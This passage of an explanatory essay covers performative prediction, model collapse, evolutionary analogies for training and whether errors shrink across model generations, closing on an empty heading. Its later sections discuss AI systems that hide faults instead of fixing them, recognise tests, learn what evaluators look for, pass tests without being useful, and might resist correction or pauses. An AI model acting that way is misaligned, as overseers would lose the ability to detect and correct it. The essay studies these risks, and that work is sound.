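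The factor arises because moving the weights by one unit shifts the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Since the loss has curvature of at least γ, the point where the slope is zero then moves by at most εβ/γ.

Suppose a video service predicts how many minutes its viewers will watch, and queues up more video when the prediction is higher. When the service predicts x minutes, viewers watch 10 + 0.5x minutes on average. Training minimises half the squared error, for which γ and β are both 1, so retraining converges if ε is below 1. Here ε is 0.5. The mean of the data minimises this loss, so a service that starts by predicting 0 then predicts 10, 15 and 17.5, and approaches 20. The distance to 20 halves every round and falls below 0.01 after 11 rounds.

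If each predicted minute added 1.2 minutes of viewing instead, the predictions would be 10, 22 and 36.4, and would keep growing. (Real viewers go to bed eventually.)

Retraining can also go back and forth forever. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below ½ and 0 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and 0, and no stable point exists. They also show that if the loss is convex but not strongly convex, retraining can jump between two extremes however small ε is.

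### Neural networks and old data

A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so this theorem doesn't cover it. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, assume instead that the data depend on the model's predictions. This is more realistic, because users react to what a model outputs and never see its weights. The loss then only has to be strongly convex in the predictions, as squared error is. If M is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to a prediction, and C limits how much rarer deployment can make any kind of input, retraining converges when

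√(Cε) × M/γ < 1

In exchange, they need a stricter measure of how far the data shift, the χ² divergence. It is infinite if a release produces data that had zero probability before, so the theorem doesn't cover a model that attracts entirely new kinds of requests. They show that with the original measure, retraining could oscillate forever at any value of ε. For a network that can only approximate the best predictions, they prove that retraining converges to a region around the stable point, under a condition twice as strict. The proof also assumes that every round of training finds the best fit or close to it. Their experiments used a simulated credit-scoring task and a network with only six hidden units.

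Keeping old data can help when retraining overshoots. Suppose higher predictions lower the outcome, so that its mean is 10 − 1.1x when the prediction is x. Starting from 0, retraining on only the latest data gives predictions of 10, −1, 11.1 and −2.2, and the swings keep growing. Training on the last two rounds gives 10, 4.5, 2.0, 6.4 and 5.4, and the predictions settle near 4.8. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that averaging two rounds raises the limit in a condition like Mofakhami and colleagues' from 1 to about 1.15. Averaging would not help the video service whose viewers add 1.2 minutes for each minute predicted, because its predictions move further and further in one direction instead of overshooting.

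### A stable point can be a bad place to stop

Now suppose half of the video service's viewers always watch 10 minutes, and the other half watch 10 minutes plus everything in the queue, or 10 + x. The mean is still 10 + 0.5x and ε is still 0.5, so retraining produces the same predictions as before. But the variance of viewing times is now 0.25x², so higher predictions make viewing times harder to predict.

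| Round | Prediction | Minutes watched by each group | Expected loss after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 and 10 | 50 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 and 20 | 25 |
| 2 | 15 | 10 and 25 | 31.25 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 10 and 27.5 | 39.06 |
| Limit | 20 | 10 and 30 | 50 |

The service's prediction reaches the performative optimum of 10 after one round, but further retraining moves it away. Retraining converges, as the theorem guarantees, but the final prediction has twice the optimal loss and is no better than the initial one.

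The developers' data would mislead them throughout. After round 1, changing the prediction from 10 to 15 lowers the loss on the latest data from 25 to 12.5, but once the new model is live, the loss is 31.25. When the prediction is 20, going back to 10 would raise the loss on the current data from 50 to 100, but the loss after release would be 25. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), compares stable points to echo chambers because the data there never contradict the model.

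The definition of the mismatch also fails to account for this, because it compares models in today's environment. At 20, the mismatch is zero because no other model would do better on today's data, even though another model would halve the loss by changing the data.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable points and optima lie close together when the environment reacts weakly. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change when the data move by one unit. If the video service's predictions range from 0 to 20, L is 30 and the limit is 30, which is wider than the range itself. With ε = 0.01 and the same L, the limit would be 0.6. Developers would therefore need to know how sensitive their environment is. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) estimates this sensitivity from data, and treats language models that learn from their own deployment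 as a case of performative prediction.

To find the optimum, developers have to learn how the environment would respond to models they haven't released. The video service's records would show that the loss was lowest after round 1, but something other than the model might have changed since then. Giving separate groups of users different models would show how each model affects viewing habits. This would work less well for traffic, since all the drivers share the same roads. Gauthier and colleagues instead correct repeated RLHF toward the optimum by estimating how the policy will change its next reward model.

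Even the optimum may not be what users want. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a company can lower its loss either by learning what people do or by steering them towards behaviour that suits its objective. For example, a video service could predict its viewers very well by making them all equally hooked.

### Users' choices as an unstated reward

Language models can get this kind of feedback without anyone planning it. People post some of a model's answers online and discard others, and developers later collect the posts to train the next model. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT-3.5 was trained on web data collected after GPT-3's release, including text that people had generated with GPT-3.

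They simulated this process with Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on 1,000 tasks in each of three planning domains: rearranging stacks of blocks, scheduling Mars rovers, and pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. In each generation, the model attempted every task, and a plan-checking program took the place of users by discarding invalid plans. The researchers pooled the valid plans with those from earlier generations, kept the shortest one for each task, and fine-tuned the original model on them. The table shows the average number of tasks each model solved over three runs and the number it solved in all three.

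| Domain | Original model, average | Fifth generation, average | Original model, all runs | Fifth generation, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 52.0 | 154.0 | 5 | 38 |
| Rovers | 41.0 | 205.6 | 1 | 105 |
| Sokoban | 32.6 | 96.6 | 9 | 60 |

Most of the gain came from selection. When Corrêa and colleagues trained on all attempts, including invalid ones, the fifth generation solved only 79.3 of the block tasks. Later generations also found longer plans. Many of their block plans had up to 35 steps, while the original model's mostly had at most 20. However, the researchers tested the models on the same tasks they trained them on. By the fifth generation, the training set for blocks contained 356 valid plans, at most one per task, and the model solved 154 tasks, so some of the improvement may come from memorizing plans that earlier generations found by luck.

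Corrêa and colleagues prove that this process is a form of reinforcement learning. A basic algorithm called REINFORCE updates the weights in the direction

average of R × ∇log π(answer)

where R is the reward and π(answer) is the probability that the policy gives that answer. If R is 1 for the answers people keep and 0 for the rest, the discarded answers drop out of the average. What remains points in the same direction as ordinary fine-tuning on the kept answers. (Answers from earlier generations get a different weight.) By choosing what to post, users are setting a reward that nobody has written down.

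Developers can't easily inspect or control this reward, and it may work against their safety training. Suppose a model complies with half of the risky requests of a certain kind, and users post 10% of the compliant answers but only 1% of the refusals. About 91% of the posts will then show compliance. If each new model complies as often as the posts it was trained on, and users keep posting at the same rates, the next model will comply about 91% of the time and the one after that about 99%. Real training data also contain much besides these posts, which would slow the change.

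The experiment did not test this concern, because the checking program accepted only valid plans. It shows that iterative deployment can work when people keep the right answers, but someone who posts a medical answer because it sounds convincing is a less reliable judge than a program that checks every step.

### When users' tastes follow the model

A model can also change what its users like. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves the result in its title for fixed preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets preferences change, citing evidence that biased AI writing assistants shift their users' opinions. In each round of its mathematical model, users choose among several outputs and developers retrain the generative model on those choices. Users' preferences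 then move part of the way towards the retrained model's average output.

If developers train only on these choices, any output can become a stable point, where the model produces only that output and users have come to prefer it. Training reaches that point if the output starts with a large enough advantage in both the model and users' preferences. Users would be equally satisfied with any other output reached this way, so their approval would be weak evidence that the developers should have wanted this one.

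Adding enough fixed reference data, such as text written by people, gives the system a single equilibrium, which it reaches from any starting point. If users are at most about seven times as likely to choose their favourite output as their least favourite, the proof guarantees convergence only when users' choices make up less than 1% of the training data. This bound is cautious, so the system may well converge with a larger share.

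Reference data also don't necessarily correct bad choices. In experiments with image models, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect the model from people who deliberately chose the wrong images.

### Model collapse

Training on a model's own output can make the model worse even when nobody selects which outputs to use. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages of model collapse. In the early stage, successive models lose rare content. In the late stage, their output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. Chance alone can cause these losses. If one text in a million is of a certain kind, a sample of a million texts has about a 37% chance of containing none, and a model that exactly fits such a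 sample will never produce that kind of text.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation on text generated by the previous one. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model wrote about something that had been "translated into more than 100" languages. Keeping a random 10% of the original data in every generation reduced the damage to a minor loss of performance.

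Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers usually add new data to what they have instead of replacing it. They trained sequences of small language models on children's stories. The loss on real stories rose when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to that data. The larger data set explains only part of the difference, because models trained on an equally large but fully synthetic set still got worse, though more slowly.

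Their analysis of linear models explains the difference. Suppose the first round of training adds one unit of error. If the new data replace the old, every later round adds another unit, for a total of 100 after 100 rounds. If all the data accumulate, round i adds only 1/i², and the total never exceeds about 1.64. With a growing set of purely synthetic data, round i adds 1/i, which gives 5.2 after 100 rounds and keeps rising. Accumulation worked less well for a type of image model, whose error still rose slowly as it stopped drawing details such as glasses.

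Later research has not overturned this reply, but it has shown that avoiding collapse in this sense is a modest achievement. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count it as avoided if the error stays bounded. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) uses a stricter standard and finds that even a small share of synthetic data does harm that persists as data sets grow very large. According to the overview *Context Collapse* (2026), as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving with more data. These results are compatible because a model's error can stay bounded and still stop falling. The overview concludes that careful accumulation can prevent catastrophic outcomes but synthetic data remain a problem for scaling.

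Real models also train on one another's output. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) compares this to the spread of a disease and criticises earlier work for studying a single chain of models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that collapse depends on where the data ultimately come from. A model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing if the other model learns only from stable sources, but an unstable source can contaminate every model downstream. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) links this work to performative prediction, and its results on retraining language models agree with earlier findings that fresh or accumulated real data stabilise the loop.

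Evidence from large models over many rounds is harder to find. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' largest language model had 125 million parameters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested for collapse at a larger scale, but in a single round of training. Corrêa and colleagues saw no sign of collapse in ten generations of their planning models, though they caution that selecting good answers might only delay it.

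*Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), a position paper, examines how quickly collapse happens in a simple case where each generation learns only from samples of the previous one. The expected number of rounds before only one kind of output remains is proportional to D × log N, where D is the number of samples per round and N is the number of equally common kinds at the start. With a million samples per round and 1,000 kinds, that is on the order of seven million rounds, and the paper concludes that total collapse is virtually no threat at present. Rare content can disappear much sooner, as the one-in-a-million example shows, and a test of average performance would barely detect the loss.

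## How much does evolutionary mismatch tell us about trained AI systems?

Natural selection is a loop of trial and correction, like iterated training, but much older. Some organisms leave more offspring than others in their environment, and their genes become more common in the next generation. Biologists have studied how well this process keeps up with environmental change, and some writers on AI have drawn conclusions from it about training.

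An evolutionary mismatch is a change in the environment that stops a trait from doing what selection favoured it for, or makes it do that less well. Peppered moths in England used to be nearly all white with black spots, which hid them from birds on lichen-covered trees. In the mid-1800s, factory pollution killed the lichens and exposed the dark bark, making the pale moths easy to see. Dark moths, which had been very rare, became common. After the air got cleaner, pale moths outnumbered dark ones again.

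A mismatch can also arise when an organism relies on a cue that no longer indicates what it needs in a new environment. Some marine bacteria in the northern hemisphere contain tiny magnets that pull them towards geomagnetic north, which there is also downwards, towards the low-oxygen water they need. In the southern hemisphere, the same bacteria would swim up into oxygen-rich water. The CoinRun agent failed in a similar way when it ran right, as it had learned to do, and missed the coin.

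An evolutionary mismatch isn't necessarily harmful. A mouse's ability to escape cats is useless where there are no cats, but the mouse is better off there. An AI system's mismatch, J(m) − J(m*), is a shortfall by definition, so findings about one kind of mismatch don't automatically apply to the other.

### Why selection leaves organisms poorly fitted

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) examine when people could hope to improve on the human body. For any proposed improvement, they ask why humans have not already evolved it, and they accept three kinds of answer.

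The first is that trade-offs have changed. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. When food was scarce, a brain that used more energy could have done more harm than good. Where food is plentiful, the brain may use less energy than would be best.

Evolved traits can also suit people poorly because selection favours traits that spread genes, while people value other things. For example, people soon get used to good fortune and want more. This may have helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but it makes contentment harder.

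The last is that selection can't reach some solutions, or hasn't reached them yet. Proteins can't build diamond tooth enamel, however useful it would be. Selection can also get stuck in a local optimum. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that early humans would have been better off without an appendix, which easily becomes infected. But a smaller appendix is more prone to infection than a larger one, so selection may be unable to eliminate it gradually. And when conditions keep changing, a population may never fully adapt to them.

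These answers correspond roughly to the three parts of an AI system's mismatch. Changed trade-offs and slow adaptation are forms of lag, and the human appendix is a case of optimisation error. The conflict between genes and human values resembles objective error, except that humans are judging the process that produced them, whereas AI developers judge the system they produced. Nobody intended humans to maximise their fitness, so someone who chooses not to have children has not failed to meet a designer's objective.

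### How far a population trails a moving optimum

Quantitative genetics, the study of traits such as height that many genes influence, has a formula for lag. Bürger and Krall (2004), in *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments*, describe a trait whose best value rises by k every generation. An individual's chance of survival falls along a bell curve as its trait departs from that value. Let G be the genetic variance of the trait and V the width of the fitness peak, both in units of the variance that comes from non-genetic causes. In each generation, the population's average closes a share

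s = G/(V + G)

of the gap between it and the best value. This share plays the part of η in the tracking model for retrained AI systems, so the steady lag is again the speed of change divided by the share closed:

lag = k/s = k(V + G)/G

With k = 0.05, G = 1 and V = 20, selection closes 1/21 of the gap per generation, and the lag settles at 1.05.

Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, explain why the lag stops growing. A well-adapted population is near the top of its fitness peak, where selection is weak, so at first it falls behind the moving optimum. As the gap grows, selection gets stronger, until the population moves as fast as the optimum. On a flatter peak, the population has to fall further behind before selection is strong enough for it to keep up. Widening the peak from V = 20 to V = 50 increases the lag from 1.05 to 2.55.

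A population can survive only if its average member leaves at least one surviving offspring. In Bürger and Krall's model, average survival is

√((V − 1)/(V + G)) × exp(−lag²/(2(V + G)))

for a large population. In the example, a lag of 1.05 reduces survival by only about 2.6%. If each individual produces two offspring, the population can just replace itself at a lag of about 5.2, which it reaches when k is about 0.25. If the environment changes any faster, the population dies out. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* (2019) applies this kind of test to wild animals by comparing their estimated lag with the critical one.

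Real limits are probably lower than the one in this example. In *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025) simulated about 120,000 populations with characteristics taken from studies of natural populations. Only 5.1% survived 240,000 generations of steady change. The researchers concluded that most species can sustain a change of at most 2–4% of the trait's standard deviation per generation. The example's limit of k = 0.25 is about 18% on that scale.

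A population that falls too far behind changes in its environment shrinks and loses genetic variation, which slows its adaptation further. A chatbot that falls behind gives worse answers, but its developers can still retrain it just as quickly, provided it has kept its plasticity (its ability to learn from new training).

### The argument from human evolution

The best-known argument from evolution to AI is about goals. Throughout the history of life, selection has favoured genes that raise inclusive fitness, roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes through its own offspring and by helping relatives who share them. Selection gave humans drives, such as the desire for sex, that raised inclusive fitness in ancestral conditions. With contraception, people can now satisfy this desire without having children. So even very long and strong training on an objective may produce a system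 that stops serving that objective when conditions change.

The argument has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that a drive keeps working in the same way regardless of what originally favoured it, so its results in a new environment may differ from the old ones by an unknown amount. CoinRun demonstrates this in a trained system. The strong version is that the human case gives reason to expect the results to differ drastically by default. Most of the dispute is about the strong version.

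### Are modern people a new training run?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison between evolution and AI training. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when AI systems suddenly become far more capable and the methods that kept them aligned stop working. People who expect it often point out that human civilisation advanced much faster than biological evolution did.

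Pope attributes that speed to a peculiarity of evolution. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the genes once. Other animals lose almost all of this learning when they die. Humans pass some of it on through culture, and if even one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers have no comparable amount of lost learning to recover, because they already put most of their computing into training the model itself.

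He objects to the argument about goals because each brain learns throughout its own life, from rewards and from errors in its predictions. No modern person was trained on the savannah and then deployed in a city. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore two "training runs" of the same kind of system on different data, and differences between them can't show how one trained system would behave in a new environment.

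This objection is strong if we compare the trained system to a person. But selection also shaped the reward circuits that each brain learns from, and those circuits carry over between environments. They are like a reward model that developers fitted to old answers and then used to train a new policy. Dolls and some cartoon characters exaggerate the features that make babies appealing, and can draw a stronger response than most real babies. A reward model that overrates long answers fails in a similar way. On this reading, human evolution illustrates an outdated reward more than a policy that generalises badly.

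Even then, the comparison is loose. Pope points out that nothing in the brain's training signal refers to inclusive fitness, whereas developers try to write their objective into the signal. Selection also doesn't correct what an animal learns during its life. Developers can inspect a model partway through training and change the reward, as Cursor did when Composer began asking questions to avoid risky edits.

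One reader of Pope's essay asked whether newer training methods make the analogy with evolution apply again. Some models now write out very long reasoning on hard problems, which looks a bit like a lifetime of learning that earns a single score at the end. Another reader replied that developers can also train on the contents of the reasoning, while natural selection can't encode an animal's experiences in its genes. The model also keeps its weights after each problem, so it doesn't start from nothing as a newborn does. The first difference disappears if developers reward only the final answer.

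### Was fitness ever the target?

Another objection is that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and is not the trait being selected for. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths lets only the palest reproduce. The genes for paleness then have the highest fitness, but the breeder was selecting for colour. In nature the favoured trait keeps changing, as it did when English moths turned dark and then pale again. It would be surprising if such a process had produced minds that pursue fitness.

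On this view, humans have stayed close to what selection favoured. Most people still have the several desires it gave them, including the desires to have children and to protect them. In one 2022 study, 78% of people had children or wanted them. People also limited family size long before modern contraception, as when foraging peoples who had to carry their infants practised infanticide. If so, a model trained consistently towards one goal might keep it more reliably than humans kept theirs.

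Defenders of the analogy reply that the favoured colour did not change at random. Birds ate the more visible moths, so survival and reproduction explain every change in colour, and it is reasonable to treat them as what selection was optimising. Defenders agree that human drives have persisted, but argue that the same drives now lead to fewer children.

How far humans have departed from what evolution selected for therefore depends on the measure. They have changed little in whether they care about children but a lot in how many descendants they have. The same ambiguity applies to AI. A coding model rewarded for passing tests may keep writing code that passes tests in any environment. But if its developers wanted useful software, and passing tests was a good sign of usefulness only on the training tasks, the model can keep the rewarded trait and still write software that isn't useful. The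 contrast between shifting selection and a constant training goal is also weaker for iterated training, because developers refit reward models and revise their priorities.

### Genomes and weights

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) think the analogy is useful but stress where it fails. They are pessimistic about advanced AI and argue that some of the differences make matters worse.

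In their view, natural selection and gradient descent both blindly adjust inner parts until the outward behaviour meets a requirement. But the training data differ, since today's models learn by imitating human text and solving artificial problems, while early humans had to cooperate, compete and find mates. The two processes also store information differently. Natural selection has to encode a whole brain in a genome of 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes, and can add only a handful of bits per generation. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly. The 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1, at two bytes each, take up about 810,000 megabytes, over 1,000 times as much as the genome.

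Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the genome's limited capacity helped to make humans honest and friendly. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. A genome is too small to hold complete instructions for faking friendship, so genes that made people care about their friends were a simpler solution. A model trained by gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can learn to sound friendly without a disposition to be friendly.

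This is a hypothesis about one species, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that biologists have no settled theory of how such traits evolved. Experiments on language models give it mixed support. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on partly flawed data and found that they misbehaved mainly when a prompt resembled that data, which is consistent with the models having learned many separate patterns. But emergent misalignment, and Claude's improvement after it learned the principles behind good conduct, show that gradient descent can also produce broad dispositions.

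Yudkowsky and Soares also warn against general biological analogies, such as ranking language models at the level of an insect or a small mammal. They recommend only narrow analogies, used with care.

### What carries over

Local search carries over best. In Bürger and Krall's model, the average trait changes in each generation by

G × (slope of the logarithm of average fitness)

which is a gradient step with G as the step size. Selection and gradient descent both follow the local slope, so neither can use a better solution that lies beyond a series of worse ones. Networks have far more directions in which to escape than the appendix example suggests, but they can still stall on plateaus or settle on shortcuts.

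The formula also shows that a population with no variation (G = 0) can't respond to selection, however steep the slope. In Pagel and colleagues' simulations, the populations that survived indefinitely gained about twice as much new variation from mutation as the rest. Reinforcement learning has a similar limit, as Wolf and colleagues' stalled policies showed.

Lag carries over as well, since any learner that closes only part of a gap at each step will trail a moving target, but the speed of correction is very different. A population with s = 1/21 needs about 14 generations to close half of a sudden gap, or roughly 280 years with 20-year generations. A model that closed the same share in each five-hour round would need about three days. In a steadily changing environment, the gap that opens per round would also be about 35,000 times smaller than the gap that opens per generation. In practice,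 slow detection of faults can cancel much of this advantage.

Developers can also choose data to train a model for any change they anticipate, whereas natural selection could not prepare moths for soot before the factories came.

Developers can also return to an earlier checkpoint or train a new network, whereas an evolving population has to build on the bodies it already has. Bostrom and Sandberg make a similar point about human engineers, who can start from a goal and work backwards to the changes it requires.

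These differences make the human record a poor guide to how large an AI system's mismatch will be or how long it will last. The human record is also a single case, whereas developers can experiment on AI systems directly. The CoinRun experiments are better evidence that a trained goal can fail in a new setting, because the researchers knew what they had rewarded and could change the training levels to see what fixed the problem.

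## Do errors shrink or grow from one generation of models to the next?

Developers rarely start a new model from nothing. They often build it on an earlier model's weights or train it on an earlier model's output, so it can inherit errors much as an organism inherits genes. Earlier models have also begun to do some of the correcting, as when Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to behave better. A simple equation describes what happens to the errors over many generations:

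next error = a × current error + b

Here a is the share of the current error that remains after correction, and b is the new error that each generation adds. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, an error of 1 falls to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 over the next three generations, and eventually settles at 0.2. If a is below 1, the error settles at b/(1 − a), so weak correction can leave a large error. With a = 0.9 and the same b, an error of 1 stays at 1. With a = 1.2, even an error of 0.1 grows to 0.22, 0.36 and 0.54, and keeps growing.

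An error can grow when a model prepares its successor's training data. Pope and two collaborators imagine a model that removes texts it finds implausible from a data set. If it is slightly biased against some group, it will remove more of the favourable texts about them, and the next model will learn a stronger bias. Suppose favourable and unfavourable texts are equally common at the start, and each generation discards 10% of the remaining favourable ones and none of the unfavourable ones. After ten generations, unfavourable texts would outnumber favourable ones by nearly three to one.

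### Christiano's basin of attraction

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano gives a reason to expect a to be below 1. He calls an AI system corrigible if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Most agents would prefer successors that share their own preferences, so an agent with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences would pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent would instead prefer successors that share the overseer's preferences. It doesn't have to know exactly what these are, because it knows the overseer would want any misunderstanding fixed.

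Christiano concludes that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, a range of starting points from which the process leads to an acceptable result, so developers only need to start within that range. He compares successive systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, who drift back to the middle after a misstep, rather than on a balance beam.

Whether errors shrink or grow depends on why the system accepts correction. If it does so only because it shares people's long-term goals, a slight difference in goals could turn it into an adversary. Christiano prefers a system that acts on what its overseer wants now, which includes the ability to switch it off. He thinks such a system could easily predict that people would object to being misled.

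A basin can have an edge beyond which errors grow. Suppose that a worse system helps less with its own correction, so that a = 0.5 + current error, and that b = 0.04. An error of 0.1 stays at 0.1, and any other error below 0.4 moves towards 0.1, but an error above 0.4 grows. If b rises above 0.0625, the error grows from every starting point, so there is no basin. Even if Christiano is right about corrigible systems, developers could therefore lose the benefit by changing too much between generations.

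He admits that his argument mostly concerns situations like those in training. A learned disposition to be corrigible can fail in unfamiliar situations like any other disposition, and he doesn't claim that corrigibility protects against this. He expected plenty of evidence long before superintelligence, because people would see whether AI systems could predict what their overseers object to. But successful predictions would show only that a system knows what people want. Better evidence for the basin would be a series of models in which each helped remove faults from the next, including faults nobody had asked it to look for.

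### Can developers correct what their tests don't reveal?

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) argues that this process will fix the visible problems and then stall. The essay's analogy is a shipbuilder who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Fixing every leak that appears on the lake is the easy part, but the builder also needs a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

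The essay's argument starts with the AI systems that developers test now, which control little and have learned little since training. A later system may have run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own aims. One reader replied that engineers often reproduce distant conditions, for instance by putting bolts in warm seawater so that ten years of corrosion takes about a month. The author answered that extrapolating from safe tests to unsafe settings takes more theoretical understanding than AI researchers have.

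The next premise is that systems with different motives can pass the same tests. One system might defer to people because it wants to, another out of a habit it would drop on reflection, and a third only while it believes people know more than it does. A reader asked whether the argument assumed that the system had no real motive to be corrigible. The author replied that this was closer to a conclusion than an assumption, because training doesn't fully determine the system's motive and later improvements wouldn't fix many of the resulting flaws.

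The essay also claims that developers can't tell whether training has fixed bad behaviour or only hidden it. The easiest way to remove bad behaviour is to train against examples of it, but this may only teach the model to pass the test. In Anthropic's blackmail research, training on dilemmas similar to the test improved only the test score, while training on principles generalised.

Finally, the author doubts that the AI's own help would be enough, because the system can only guess how it will behave after its circumstances change, and by then it may no longer want to help. Another reader asked why it couldn't notice and report problems as they arose. The author agreed that it could when a change is gradual, but expected many changes to be quick, as when someone stops endorsing a habit the first time they think about it. Readers pointed out that people often keep such habits for years, and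 that believers often lose their religion in stages. They disagree about whether the warning signs would last long enough for developers to act.

Hidden errors could mislead developers. Suppose each generation adds 0.1 of visible error and training removes four-fifths of it. The remaining fifth stops showing up in tests but survives in every later model. Developers would see no error in tests after each correction, but after ten generations the hidden error would be 0.2. The fraction of error carried into the next generation, a, would appear to be zero for visible errors but would be 1 for hidden ones.

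The author considers this approach to building advanced AI "near guaranteed to fail". The author bases that estimate on imagining many ways a system could pass every test and later go wrong, and concedes that this method can overstate the risk by encouraging far-fetched ideas, or understate it by missing real flaws. The premises make hidden errors plausible, but they don't establish how common they are. Good test results would not reassure the author much, because a capable system may recognise a test. A way to read a system's actual beliefs and desires, or to predict how a repair will affect its behaviour in new conditions, would be more persuasive.

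### When trial and error fails

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth argued more generally that developers will probably succeed if they can see problems and keep trying solutions, so most of the danger lies in cases where they can't. A sudden jump in capabilities is one such case, because developers would have to get the new system right on the first try. It would also violate Christiano's low-stakes condition.

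Problems can also become hidden without any intent to deceive. Wentworth imagines an executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages. The programmers make the software fail silently, and the customers are no better off. He argues that RLHF has the same effect because it rewards whatever looks good to people, including mistakes they systematically overlook.

Other faults go unnoticed because nobody knows what to test. In another of his examples, an AI system designs a cheap fusion generator, and nobody asks whether people could turn it into a bomb. Laboratory tests of leaded petrol didn't reveal its harms because the harms took decades of large-scale use to appear.

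Wentworth doubts that an AI adviser would solve this. A medieval lord who had never seen gunpowder couldn't tell which adviser to believe if one said the powder would explode and another said it gave visions. Developers would face a similar difficulty if an earlier model diagnosed a fault in its successor that they did not understand.

A long run of clean tests is weak evidence against Wentworth's view, since he would expect clean tests whether developers had removed the faults or hidden them. Researchers could learn more by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether developers who don't know about it can find and remove it.

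However, iteration can partly succeed. Fields differ in how quickly and clearly they get feedback, and researchers can sometimes turn a problem that seems untestable into one they can test. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, also argued in *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) that long chains of reasoning accumulate errors when experiments don't check them. If each step of an argument were 95% reliable, 20 independent steps would all be right only about 36% of the time.

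Max Harms, who has proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, addresses Wentworth's challenge in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He considers whether developers could start with a system that behaves corrigibly in familiar settings and carefully make it fully corrigible. But he thinks any attempt to build a superintelligence this way is reckless, and he expects it to fail.

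### Alignment as feedback control

Millidge is more hopeful. His *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025) is about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve themselves or build their successors. He argues that a roughly aligned model could be a good enough start if developers kept correcting it, just as spacecraft reach their destinations by measuring and correcting their course. He compares the search for perfect initial values to launching a rocket at exactly the right angle to hit Mars and then never steering it.

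A controller needs a target, sensors that measure how far the system is from it, and actuators that can push the system back toward it. For AI, the sensors would be tests and methods of inspecting a model's internals, and the actuators would include further training. The actuators needn't be precise, but they must push in the right direction, and together they must affect every way the model could go wrong. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework of this general kind for monitoring and controlling drift during self-improvement.

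A good controller can become useless if its measurements arrive late. Suppose a positive error means that a model acts too freely, and a negative one that it is too cautious. If developers subtract the current generation's whole measured error, an error of 1 drops to 0 in the next generation. If they subtract the previous generation's error instead, the sequence runs 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and then repeats. Subtracting only half of the old error makes the swings die out, but correction takes longer. Millidge suggests pausing after each round of self-improvement until the tests are finished, which a rocket in flight can't do. He thinks a mostly aligned system should at least not strongly resist a pause.

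The rocket analogy is weakest on the sensors, because a model can learn what its evaluators look for, whereas a rocket doesn't learn to make its instruments show the right course. Millidge points out that people will probably control the hardware and have access to every weight, so in theory they can observe almost everything. He accepts that interpreting what they observe will probably take significant advances. Without those advances, developers would control only the errors their tests detect, which is what Wentworth warns about.

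Millidge recommends trying these methods first on weaker systems and in toy models of self-improvement. The most useful result would be evidence that correction can repeatedly bring a model back after researchers deliberately push it off course, and can do so faster than new errors appear. The model's recovery would have to show up on measures that the controller had not used.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

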